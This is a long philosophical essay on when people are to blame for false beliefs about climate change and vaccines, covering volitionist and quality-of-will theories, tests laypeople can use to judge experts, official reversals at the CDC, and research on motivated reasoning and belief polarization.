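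Quality-of-will theorists can easily grade blame. The stronger and more obvious the evidence a person would ignore, the less he cares and the more he is to blame. In his earlier paper, Robichaud doubted that volitionists could do the same, since a person either knowingly failed to inquire or didn't. But volitionists could still say that a man who knowingly avoids a five-minute talk with his neighbour is more to blame than one who gives up after an evening of reading contradictory websites. This wouldn't help them judge Tex, since they don't blame him at all.

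Some kinds of difficulty are poor excuses for ignorance. The philosopher Gwen Bradford points out that a lazy person finds it hard to look anything up, and nobody would excuse him for that. Like Vanderheiden, she thinks people owe more effort when more is at stake, but she is stricter, holding that if ignorance will cause very serious harm, the person is to blame almost regardless of how hard it would have been to find out. If this standard were applied to the total harm from climate change, hardly anyone would have an excuse.

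Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, replies that Bradford's example shows only that people differ, so we can't expect the same of everyone. To find out the truth, Tex would have to give up sources that his family has trusted for generations, and they have always told him that the alternatives are propaganda, so his difficulty isn't laziness.

Pongiglione rejects volitionism because, on that view, people have a duty to find out only if they already suspect that they should. She gives the example of Samuel, who buys potatoes from Bethal in South Africa, where farmers brutally mistreated prison labourers. In 1958 he knows nothing about this and has no reason to ask. The following year a boycott draws wide publicity. If Samuel is still buying the potatoes in 1960 and has never thought to ask about them, Pongiglione would blame him, because by then he could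 be expected to have heard. A buyer in Cape Town would have an excuse if the news had never reached that city.

Pongiglione therefore begins with the quality of the information available to a person. She asks whether misinformation about the subject is common, whether the person can consult an expert, how hard it is to recognise a reliable source, and whether the people around them know the facts. If all four are in the person's favour, their ignorance is always culpable. Otherwise, she asks whether they made as much effort as they could at that time in their life.

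She thinks a parent who has heard that MMR causes autism can learn from a paediatrician that it doesn't, and is to blame if she prefers rumours on social media. This is reasonable if the paediatrician listens and the parent has some reason to trust him. But Navin described mothers who asked their doctors and got only mockery, so having access to an expert did them little good.

Climate change is a harder case. Pongiglione thinks nearly everyone in the West has heard of it and that the traditional media mostly report the scientists' view. But few people can talk to a climate scientist, laypeople may struggle with the IPCC's reports, and there is plenty of misinformation. Even so, she thinks people who consult several sources, consider objections and are willing to change their minds will probably get the basic facts right.

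Tex would probably say he does all this. He follows the news closely and may well think he has compared several sources, though all of them are hostile to climate science. Pongiglione would tell him to read something from the other side. This is good advice, but, as Levy points out, people change their sources only if they already doubt them. It is also hard to tell whether he has made as much effort as he could. He has spent far more time on the subject than Norm, and more than many people who accept the science.

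### Careful people and careless ones

Pongiglione's standard suggests that a person is to blame for ignorance about the climate if he is too lazy to check, won't listen to objections or never questions what he already believes. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, uses epistemic vices like these to answer the volitionists' regress. He argues that a person can be to blame for ignorance that results from his vices even if he never knowingly neglected a duty, as long as he had the ability and opportunity to learn better. His list of vices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also includes arrogance, dismissiveness and incuriosity.

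FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect Potter to correct his dismissiveness, because he doesn't see it as a vice and so has no reason of his own to correct it. But accepting that reply would excuse arrogant people just because they don't notice their arrogance.

FitzPatrick's account fits Tex in one respect, since Tex is certainly dismissive. But Tex learned to be dismissive from the same people who taught him what to believe about the climate, and he had poor opportunities to learn better. A journalist who had worked alongside climate scientists for years and still dismissed them would have much less of an excuse.

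Other people are wrong about climate change without having any of these vices. Pongiglione explains that some pseudoscience is so well made that only an expert would recognise it. A layperson may also hear scientists and economists debate which forecasts are likely, or whether to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer world, and conclude that they disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Pongiglione thinks it is unlikely but possible that a careful person could read several articles and still come away with the wrong idea.

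False claims may do some damage even to people who aren't fooled by them. Pongiglione and Martini (2022), in *Epistemic Harm, Social Consequences*, cite evidence that people store false claims in memory and later rely on them, sometimes even when they knew enough to recognise the claims as false. People who believe the claims also begin to distrust the experts who contradict them, and then friends who side with the experts, until nobody they still trust is likely to correct them.

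Pongiglione and Martini argue that climate disinformation does the most harm to people with little education, who also tend to be poorer. Academics in any field can usually tell a scientific paper from an imitation by checking where it appeared, who wrote it and what it cites. People who never went to university often don't know how to do this. Pongiglione and Martini add that people in disadvantaged groups are more likely to feel inferior and accept what others tell them, while privileged people are more likely to be arrogant. Distrust of institutions is also more common among poorer people, so the friends and relatives they rely on may pass the disinformation on. Believing it may also harm their health, since burning fossil fuels pollutes the air nearby, and someone who has learned to ignore warnings about emissions may vote against rules that would protect him.

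Pongiglione and Martini admit that their reasoning is rough. They infer much of the pattern from general links between education, income and distrust, without measuring who believed a particular campaign. Kahan's finding about well-informed conservatives counts against this pattern, as do the studies of educated American parents who choose not to vaccinate. Education may help people recognise a fake paper, but it may also help them defend a belief they already hold.

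If Pongiglione and Martini are right, people who believe the same falsehood aren't all equally to blame. A graduate who knows how to check a paper and doesn't bother has a worse excuse than someone who left school at sixteen and never learned how. Pongiglione and Martini see the harm to poorer people as another reason to hold those who deliberately spread disinformation legally responsible, as Torcello proposed.

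### Choosing between the theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two ways to decide between theories of culpable ignorance, one of which is to compare them with our ordinary judgements about particular cases. Volitionists do badly on this test. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Bjornsson describes Vera, who knows there might be a vase outside a museum door but thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it because the museum shouldn't have put it there. She seems to be to blame, but she believes she is doing nothing wrong, so volitionists have to excuse her unless she knowingly neglected some earlier duty to think harder about it.

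Other cases cause trouble for quality-of-will theorists. The philosopher George Sher imagines Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She has to deal with an unexpected crisis there, forgets about the dog for hours and comes back to find it unconscious. Sher thinks she is to blame although she loves the dog and didn't knowingly neglect it. Philosophers who agree with him say people are to blame if they could and should have known better.

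Samuel Murray and colleagues found that ordinary people judge forgetful people much as Sher does, considering mainly whether the person had a good opportunity to remember, not how much the person cared. By this standard, we might blame Norm more than Tex, because Norm could have found out so easily. Robichaud's comparison doesn't cover this possibility. But Levy and the philosopher Matthew Talbert think people judge Alessandra harshly because they see the suffering dog and wrongly assume she didn't care. Rosen and Zimmerman go further, arguing that we should follow the best theory of responsibility even if it overturns many of our ordinary judgements.

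The encyclopedia also suggests asking what kind of responsibility we have in mind. Volitionists want to know whether it is fair to hold something against a person, so they ask whether he could reasonably have done better. Many quality-of-will theorists are more interested in what an act or attitude reveals about him. Both are sensible questions, and they can have different answers. We might think badly of Tex for his contempt for scientists and still consider it unfair to penalize him for something he had so little chance of avoiding.

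If we adopt volitionism, we have to accept that very few people are to blame for being ignorant about the climate. Rosen thinks we can't be confident even about those few, because people so often persuade themselves at the last moment that what they are about to do is right. FitzPatrick gives the example of Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem right because the people in his lab depended on him for their salaries.

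FitzPatrick thinks we can sometimes tell whether people know they are doing wrong. He says that while he is eating a large bowl of chocolate ice cream, he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't be. Guilt or shame felt during an act is good evidence, though not proof, that someone knows he is doing wrong. This could help us judge Strat, who might feel uneasy whenever he sees his neighbour. It tells us little about Tex, who thinks he has seen through a hoax and so sees no reason to feel guilty.

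Clifford's shipowner is a difficult case for volitionists. If he believed at the time that he ought to have the ship inspected, they can blame him. But if he persuaded himself that he didn't need to before he had fully admitted that he ought to, they have to excuse him, although most of us would think that he had made things worse by deceiving himself.

Quality-of-will theorists can blame Tex either way, but they need to know a good deal about people's motives. Arpaly's test is whether a person would keep his belief if he met strong evidence against it. We could apply it to Solomon by watching what he does when he meets capable women. But if Tex reads an IPCC report and rejects it, we learn very little, because an honest man who believed its authors were lying would reject it too. Robichaud also describes a man called Ariel who behaves just like someone who doesn't care. Ariel ignores his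 carbon footprint because he thinks the climate isn't changing, but he would live quite differently if he learned that it was.

According to *Science Denial from Post Truth to Post Trust* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosophers Steven Nadler and Lawrence Shapiro think that people who call climate change a hoax or blame vaccines for autism form their beliefs irresponsibly and even wilfully. If these people know that they are neglecting a duty to think more carefully, volitionists would have to condemn them too. But we can't tell from the beliefs alone whether they know this. Asking Tex wouldn't help much, since he would say that the scientists are lying whether he had honestly concluded this or just didn't want to listen to them.

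## Whether a layperson can tell which experts to trust

Tex's best excuse is that the truth about the climate was hard for him to find. He couldn't have checked the research himself, so he would have had to work out which experts to believe. Philosophers disagree about whether people without scientific training can do this.

### The novice and two experts

A novice may have to choose between two apparent experts who give opposite answers to a question, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed in an influential 2001 paper. She can't just compare their evidence, because judging it requires expertise. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, explains that she has to use indirect signs instead, such as each speaker's reputation or whether their story is consistent.

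According to Levy, philosophers who have worked on this problem mostly recommend judging experts by the same signs: credentials, track record, skill in argument, honesty and agreement with other experts. Laypeople can occasionally assess some of these easily. In 2003 the American columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had supported the invasion of Iraq, wrote that if nobody found weapons of mass destruction there within five months, "we will have a credibility problem". Nobody did, and anyone who followed the news could see that he had been wrong. But scientists seldom make predictions that a layperson can check so easily.

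Goldman thought a novice might also notice that one expert could answer the other's objections but not vice versa. He was more cautious about relying on how many people agree with an expert, because if a guru's followers repeat whatever he tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers is no more evidence than his word alone. Levy replies that people almost never defer so completely, since even young children will reject what a parent tells them if a stranger tells them something more plausible.

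### Anderson's tests

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned these signs into a procedure. She was worried about democracy because citizens have to vote on policies that depend on research they can't judge. She argues that they can still assess the researchers. She assumes they have only a high school education, basic web skills, and access to whatever scholarly work is online.

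| Test | What the layperson looks for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Relevant training, published research in the field, and recognition from other researchers |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past fraud or plagiarism, misleading statistics or quotations, and false accusations against opponents |
| Responsiveness to criticism | Whether the person submits work to peer review, shares data and methods, answers refutations, and keeps away from theories that the public knows to be baseless |
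| Consensus | Reviews of published research, fair surveys of trustworthy experts, and reports from leading bodies such as national academies |

Expertise comes in eight grades. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, then scientists with a doctorate in another field, and then outsiders with a relevant skill, such as statisticians. Above them are people with a doctorate in the field itself, those who regularly publish research in it, those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the leaders of the field. The word of people in the top three grades should count for much more.

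Anderson illustrates the test of responsiveness with a man who says he denies evolution because there are no fossils of animals in transition from one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man repeats his claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed the test, although the reply is false. A layperson can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore their critics, but not people who answer them badly.

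When nearly all of a varied group of experts agree, laypeople should accept their conclusion. Otherwise they should suspend judgement.

### Testing a climate petition

In the earlier example, Dale's chain of deference ended in a petition. The Oregon Petition is a real petition of this kind, and Anderson shows how a layperson could examine it.

A layperson assessing the Oregon Petition would begin with the signatories' expertise. The organisers claimed 31,072 signatures by 2008. Of these signatories, 3,697 claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and only 1,400, less than 5% of the total, claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 of those 1,400 and found one active researcher. Six of the 30 said they would no longer sign, and eight said they had signed after an informal evaluation.

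The petition also fails the test of honesty. Its organisers sent it out with a report they had formatted to look like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, including a fake volume number and publication date.

A layperson can test responsiveness by looking at how each side handles mistakes. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann and colleagues published a reconstruction of northern hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. Its graph, called the "hockey stick" because of its shape, showed a steep recent rise. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick published objections in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the main result. Mann published new work with better data, and other scientists reached similar results by different methods. Opponents of climate science ignored all this and went on accusing him of fraud.

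Finally, the layperson can check whether experts agree. One review of published climate research found that 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97% agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Dozens of scientific societies and 32 national academies had endorsed this view, and no national or international scientific body rejected it.

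Anderson found all this on Wikipedia or through its links, and Wikipedia was the first lasting result when she searched Google for "global warming". The third site listed rejected the science but disclosed that a pro-business think tank paid for it. She concludes that the tests are easy for anyone with ordinary schooling and web access.

Counting the signatories' degrees is easy, but judging the hockey stick dispute is harder. Anderson writes that climate deniers don't publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed journals. Yet a layperson who looked up McIntyre and McKitrick's paper would find it in a journal called *Energy and Environment*, with a volume number and page numbers, and would then have to find out how good the journal was.

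People also need a reason to start looking. Anderson cites a study in which nearly 60% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested that the existence or causes of warming were uncertain, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. A reader of those articles could easily think she already knew that scientists were divided. Anderson therefore recommends changing public debate, not just telling people to look harder. Her tests show that Dale could have found the truth in an evening, but we need a further argument to show that he should have thought to try.

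### Epistemic pollution

Levy thinks Anderson is far too optimistic. He says ordinary people know the signs of expertise perfectly well, but other people fake them. The fakes fool some people and, when exposed, make others trust genuine experts less.

The American College of Pediatricians is a right-wing group that a small number of paediatricians set up to promote their views, which they were entitled to do. But it seems to speak for American paediatricians in general, and when it issued a statement condemning gender reassignment surgery, many people thought this was the view of the whole profession. The main professional body, the American Academy of Pediatrics, has a much more positive view of the surgery. Climate deniers likewise set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the IPCC.

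Journals can mislead people too. Some publishers will print poor research for a fee, and drug companies once worked with Elsevier, a large academic publisher, to produce advertising that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Even professionals disagree about which journals are sound. A journal published by Frontiers printed one article linking vaccines with autism, which it later retracted, and another questioning whether HIV causes AIDS. The librarian Jeffrey Beall listed Frontiers as a questionable publisher, but Levy, who has published with Frontiers, thinks it is legitimate.

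He adds that science does go wrong. Journals prefer positive results, so researchers often leave negative ones unpublished, especially when a company has paid for the trial. A Malaysian university urged its staff to cite one another, which would inflate the citation counts that Anderson tells laypeople to look at. Doctors long believed that stomach acid, often linked to stress, caused ulcers, and they were slow to accept that bacteria did. Someone who knows this may reasonably wonder which other dissenters are right.

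Levy argues that these problems make every test unreliable. A practised debater can raise objections faster than a scientist can answer them, and so appear to win. Each side accuses the other of dishonesty. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and deniers said the emails proved that the scientists had manipulated data. Three inquiries found no misconduct, but the deniers called the inquiries fraudulent too. Agreement among scientists won't persuade someone who thinks that universities refuse doctorates to dissenters, because he would expect scientists to agree whatever the truth was.

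Even specialists make mistakes. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, about how a few scientists spread doubt about smoking and climate change. She admits in the book that in the early 1990s she taught her students "both sides" of a debate about acid rain, using a soil scientist's arguments that other researchers had already refuted.

Cormick and Edelsztein, in *Scratching where it doesn’t itch*, suggest a reply to Levy. Counterfeits show that a credential doesn't prove expertise, but someone with no relevant credentials is still very unlikely to be an expert. Anderson's tests are therefore better at ruling people out than at picking the right expert. That is enough to dismiss the Oregon Petition, but it doesn't help a parent who has read only the American College of Pediatricians' statement, since the College's members really are paediatricians. She would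 need to know about the larger body to compare the two.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg proposes that laypeople look at how scientists reached their consensus. Several disciplines contribute to climate science and would notice one another's mistakes, the IPCC assesses the results, and well-funded opponents search them for errors. Levy replies that climate deniers can claim much the same about themselves. He accepts that their institutions are far less extensive than those of mainstream science, but says he knows this only because people he trusts have told him.

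The same is true of anyone who follows Anderson's procedure. She starts from Wikipedia, where editors correct one another and have to cite published work. A person who trusts Wikipedia can use it to find out whom to trust about the climate, so if Dale trusts it, he can't say the task was too hard. But Tex would probably regard Wikipedia as more left-wing propaganda, so he couldn't even begin the tests.

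Levy thinks people should defer to authoritative sources because they are authoritative, without trying to assess them. These sources represent the expert consensus or have the backing of properly constituted authorities. He considers a consensus reliable only after every relevant discipline has tested it over a long period. Climate science meets that standard, but in 2020 there was no such consensus on how governments should respond to Covid. He thought most people would still do better to defer than to dissent.

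### People who know what the experts think

Experiments that Cormick and Edelsztein cite found that people became more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet after learning how many climate scientists agree. This may be why deniers circulate petitions, which would be pointless if people didn't care whether scientists agreed.

Anti-vaccine campaigners, by contrast, mostly admit that doctors agree with each other and put this down to corruption, so proving the consensus doesn't answer them. The experts they cite may also be real. Cormick and Edelsztein studied more than 600 Twitter posts by Doctors for the Truth, a group that began in Germany and spread misinformation about Covid vaccines in Spain and Latin America. Of the posts that cited experts, 76% in Argentina, 82% in Peru and 64% in Chile cited accredited specialists, such as immunologists. These specialists reach at least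 the fifth of Anderson's eight grades. They do worst on responsiveness, because they took their claims to the public without submitting them to peer review.

Andrew Wakefield does badly on all the tests. But Cormick and Edelsztein quote Goldenberg's observation that his distance from organised science makes him seem trustworthy to his followers. His followers see the regulator's decision to strike him off the medical register as proof that the establishment was afraid of him.

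The contrast between the two movements is overstated. Tex knows that climate scientists agree but thinks they are brainwashed, while some hesitant parents have never heard how strong the evidence on MMR is. Anderson's tests can help people on either subject who don't know what the experts think. People who do know but suspect corruption need evidence that the experts are independent of one another. A parent who believed one immunologist has a better excuse than a parent who believed a tennis player, but she loses that excuse once she learns that nearly all other immunologists disagree, unless she has good reason to think them corrupt.

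De Cruz doubts that counterfeit experts explain much of the climate denial among American conservatives. She cites a study of newspapers and television channels popular with Republicans from the 1980s to 2015. Only a minority of the stories denying climate science used supposed experts, and this was especially true of Fox News. The share of coverage that reported Republican positions against climate science rose from 25% under the first President Bush to more than 40% in Barack Obama's second term. If that is right, many viewers never had to choose between two experts, because they mostly heard what their party thought. Levy's point that they could reasonably assume their politicians had consulted real experts would still apply.

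Polarised audiences may need an expert from their own side, because they take shared values as a sign of goodwill. De Cruz describes a study of Mormon students who took a semester of introductory biology. Those with an openly religious professor, who explained that Mormon doctrine is neutral about evolution, finished with a better understanding of evolution and fewer creationist beliefs than students whose professor wasn't openly religious. Whether these students could recognise a trustworthy expert therefore depended partly on which class they took. De Cruz warns that Mormons put a high value on authority, so other groups may respond differently.

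### When the official source changes

For years a parent who took Levy's advice could rely on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency told readers on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, as Good Morning America reported. But it replaced that page on 19 November 2025, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. By then the CDC reported to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine campaigner.

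CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. The page still has its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but with an asterisk. The agency revised the page again in July 2026, after which Senator Bill Cassidy said he would support the nominee for CDC director. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the "not an evidence-based claim" sentence stayed.

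Scientists objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, accused the CDC of promoting false information. She cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people (Pharmacy Times, *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*). Kennedy has been looking for the causes of autism himself. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 his research had produced no evidence of a link to vaccines. The administration was nevertheless carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which President Trump had publicly blamed for the rise in autism.

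Part of what the CDC now tells readers about vaccines and autism is true. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a lack of evidence either way isn't evidence of a link, and no study can exclude every possible harm. The agency also concedes that reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, though it criticises the studies behind them.

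The agency treats the large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines in a similar way. It mentions the reassuring main result, then highlights a figure from the supplementary tables: among children born between 2007 and 2018, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. Researchers who examine many conditions in many groups of children will find some apparent risks by chance. Anderson counts selective use of data as a sign of dishonesty. A careful reader might notice it here because the agency reports both results, but most parents would not know how to interpret a supplementary table.

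A mother who had her first child vaccinated because she trusted the CDC might read its new page in 2026 and put off her second child's vaccines. She has relied on a recognised scientific authority instead of her own judgement, as Torcello and Levy ask of laypeople. If she hasn't heard that other scientific bodies disagree, she has an excuse that she wouldn't have had two years earlier. Volitionists would excuse her because she didn't knowingly neglect a duty to find out, and quality-of-will theorists would excuse her because her mistake shows no lack of concern for anyone.

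Her excuse weakens if her paediatrician tells her that the American Academy of Pediatrics disagrees with the CDC. She then has two experts to choose between, and Anderson's tests favour the Academy. The CDC's page names no authors, so she can't assess their expertise. The official reviews it lists date from 1991 to 2021, so they can't explain why the agency changed its position in 2025. The head of the department had also campaigned against vaccines for years. She might still reasonably think that a government agency outranks a professional association, especially as the agency now claims that officials used the old wording to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

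The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman foresaw this kind of danger when he objected that Anderson's grades of expertise would hand power to any group that captured the institutions that award them. Cormick and Edelsztein reply that if a group captures only some of the institutions, experts elsewhere can still criticise it. The CDC is one agency in one country, and the researchers Kressly cites worked in seven countries. A mother can see that the agency is out of step with them, but only if someone tells her about their work.

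The new wording doesn't excuse everyone who quotes it. A campaigner who dismissed the CDC as corrupt until November 2025 and has cited it ever since isn't deferring to the agency, because he trusts it only when it agrees with him. The new wording is also a poor excuse for refusing MMR, given what the agency concedes about that vaccine.

The US government has also changed its position on climate change. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers chosen by the energy secretary. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it withdrew the finding in February 2026. More than 85 climate researchers published a joint rebuttal of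 the report, and the National Academies reaffirmed the evidence of harm.

The five included McKitrick, who had criticised the hockey stick, and Judith Curry, whom Levy describes as a climate scientist with a solid publication record who uses her skills to promote doubt. Curry would pass Anderson's test of expertise, so a layperson would have to notice that five people, however well qualified, aren't a consensus. Someone who trusted the Department of Energy might be excused for thinking that climate change is less serious than scientists say. But the report wouldn't excuse a belief that humans aren't warming the planet, because the five don't deny human-caused warming.

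Officials have much less of an excuse than the people who trust them. Vanderheiden expected governments to know more than their citizens. An official who rewrites a public health page against the advice of government scientists can't claim he had no way to tell which experts to trust.

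## Whether people reject science because they want to

Some people know who the experts are and still reject what they say because they don't want it to be true. If climate denial usually starts this way, deniers are easier to blame. A man who dismisses a danger to others because a carbon tax would cost him money seems to care too little about them, and the quality-of-will view blames people for that. If deniers instead adjust their beliefs sensibly to what they hear from people they trust, the case for blaming them is much weaker.

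In the first process, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person's wishes affect how she weighs evidence, usually without her noticing. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about it, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Motivated reasoning may explain results like this, but there is another possible explanation.

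### Kahan's experiments

Dan Kahan, whose results Levy used to argue that deniers reason as well as anyone else, thinks that motivated reasoning explains much of the dispute over climate change. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people's values often shape their factual beliefs about politically important issues. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but he can lose friends over it. A mechanic in a conservative town who warned his customers about global warming might lose some of them, so he has a reason to believe what his neighbours believe, whether or not it is true.

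In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 Americans to advise a friend who was thinking of reading a book on climate change. The book's author was an invented scientist who worked at a leading university and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some people read an extract in which he said the danger was well established, and others read one in which he said the evidence was unsettled. Everyone then judged whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

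When a scientist said the danger was established, people with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely to call him an expert than people with egalitarian values. When he was described with the same qualifications but said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely to call him an expert than individualists. Similarly, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, found that the more strongly people in American and Australian samples supported free markets, the less expertise they thought climate scientists had.

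Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the idea that people don't worry about climate change because they don't understand science. They asked American adults 22 questions about science and numbers, and how serious a risk they thought climate change was. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that the less worried people got 12.6 answers right on average and the more worried people 12.3, a trivial difference. Higher scores went with more worry among egalitarians but less among individualists, so the two groups disagreed most among people with the highest scores.

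Levy reports that Kahan found the same pattern among liberals and conservatives in 2015. Kahan's explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at finding faults, real or imagined, in evidence they want to reject. Levy also reports that climate sceptics with high scientific literacy could say quite well what climate scientists believe, for example about carbon dioxide or hurricanes. These sceptics can't claim ignorance of what the experts think.

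However, Kahan compared people who already differed in reasoning skill and did not change anyone's reasoning. People who score well probably also follow politics more closely, and a conservative who does that will hear more conservative politicians dismiss climate science. That exposure could explain his doubts even if his skill has no effect.

The 2011 experiment has a different weakness. Anyone confident that a claim is false has some reason to think less of a person who asserts it. Most of us would doubt a professor who said smoking was harmless, whatever his degrees. The individualists may have rated the scientist lower because they already believed he was wrong, rather than because they wanted him to be wrong.

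### How people can move apart without bias

Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability for updating a belief given new evidence. A person's new confidence in a claim depends on how confident she was before and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If two people agree about how likely the evidence would be in each case, they should move in the same direction, even if they started far apart. So when two people hear the same thing and move in opposite directions, at least one of them seems to be irrational.

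*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that this changes when people's other beliefs are taken into account. It discusses a 1975 experiment in which people read a fictitious report that disproved the Resurrection. Believers' faith grew stronger, while non-believers became more sceptical. Jern and colleagues suggest that a committed Christian expects people to attack her faith with false evidence, so the report is the kind of thing she would expect if her faith were true.

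Cook and Lewandowsky apply the same idea to the climate. Suppose that Ruth and Dale, the sister and brother who asked different people about the climate, both start out undecided, at 50%, about whether humans are warming the planet. They differ only in how far they trust climate scientists. Ruth thinks it 90% likely that the scientists are trustworthy, and Dale thinks it 10% likely. Both then hear that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are the cause. They also agree about how likely they would be to hear such a thing in four situations:

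| | If humans are warming the planet | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists are trustworthy | 90% | 10% |
| Scientists are not trustworthy | 10% | 50% |

The figures come from an illustration by Cook and Lewandowsky, though they also gave their two people different starting beliefs about the climate. The 50% represents the suspicion that dishonest scientists would band together to support a false theory.

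Ruth works out how likely the report would be if humans were the cause: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they weren't, it would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. Since she started undecided, her new confidence is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.14), or about 85%. For Dale, the two figures are 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. His new confidence is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.46), or about 28%. They heard the same report and followed the same rule, and neither wanted any particular answer.

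The 10% in the bottom row of the table is odd because it means that untrustworthy scientists would be much less likely to announce agreement if humans really were warming the planet. Cook and Lewandowsky didn't expect this figure to matter much, since few people think scientists are both untrustworthy and right. But if we change it to 50%, so that dishonest scientists would announce agreement either way, Dale's confidence that humans are warming the planet rises from 50% to 54%. Someone who thinks scientists would say the same thing whatever the truth has a reason to ignore them. For their agreement to lower his confidence, he needs a stranger belief, perhaps that scientists only announce agreement when the facts are against them.

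The example also leaves open how Dale came to distrust scientists. If his friends told him that scientists lie to get grants, he is in the position Levy describes. If he distrusts them because he hates their conclusion, his wishes still led him to reject it, by first making him distrust them. Support for free markets goes with distrust of climate scientists, and Cook and Lewandowsky build this into their model, but either explanation could account for it.

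In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that models of this kind have a limit. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person can't expect future evidence to push her in a particular direction, because if she did, she should already have changed her view. But people can often predict how their views will shift. If Dale took a job at a conservative radio station, he could guess that in five years he would be surer that climate change was a hoax. The standard models can explain why a surprising report drove him and Ruth apart, but they don't allow a shift he could predict to be rational. Dorst thinks it can be, and gives up the standard assumptions to defend that view.

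Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, also argues that people can grow more extreme among those who agree with them, or move further from the views of those who don't, without being irrational, although the resulting echo chambers are often bad for the group. Given these arguments, we can't infer bias just because people have moved apart. But the arguments are about what could happen, not how actual deniers came to their views.

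### Telling people what scientists think

Telling deniers how many scientists agree should help if they mainly lack information, but it should do little, or even backfire, if they reject the science because it is unwelcome.

In early 2013, Cook and Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians, some of whom first read a short text, with a graphic, explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who hadn't read it estimated the agreement at 57% on average, while those who had read it estimated 91%. In Australia, supporters of free markets moved furthest towards accepting human-caused warming. In the United States, the strongest supporters of free markets became less likely to accept it and trusted climate scientists less. Using a model fitted to the answers, the researchers traced this backfire to a small number of American conservatives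 who actively distrusted climate scientists.

The evidence for the backfire is weak. If free-market supporters in the two countries had responded alike, chance would still produce a difference in acceptance this large about six times in a hundred. Free-market views accounted for about 26% of the variation in acceptance that other factors left unexplained, while the message accounted for about 1%.

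*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a much larger experiment with 10,527 people recruited through social media, found no backfire. A third read the 97% message, a third read a version adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, and the rest read an unrelated message. The 97% message raised people's estimates of the scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It changed their own views much less, by 0.10 for the belief that humans are the main cause, 0.06 for the belief that the climate is changing and 0.05 for worry. The evidence leaned slightly against any effect on support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no difference to any of these results.

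Right-leaning people and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others, probably because they had started lower. The researchers conclude that the message doesn't polarise people, but this result is about what people think scientists believe. Tex, who regards climate scientists as brainwashed leftists, could raise his estimate to 97% and take it as proof that the brainwashing is widespread. The closest evidence on people's own beliefs is that those who had underestimated the agreement most also moved further towards believing that the climate is changing, though not clearly towards believing that humans are the cause.

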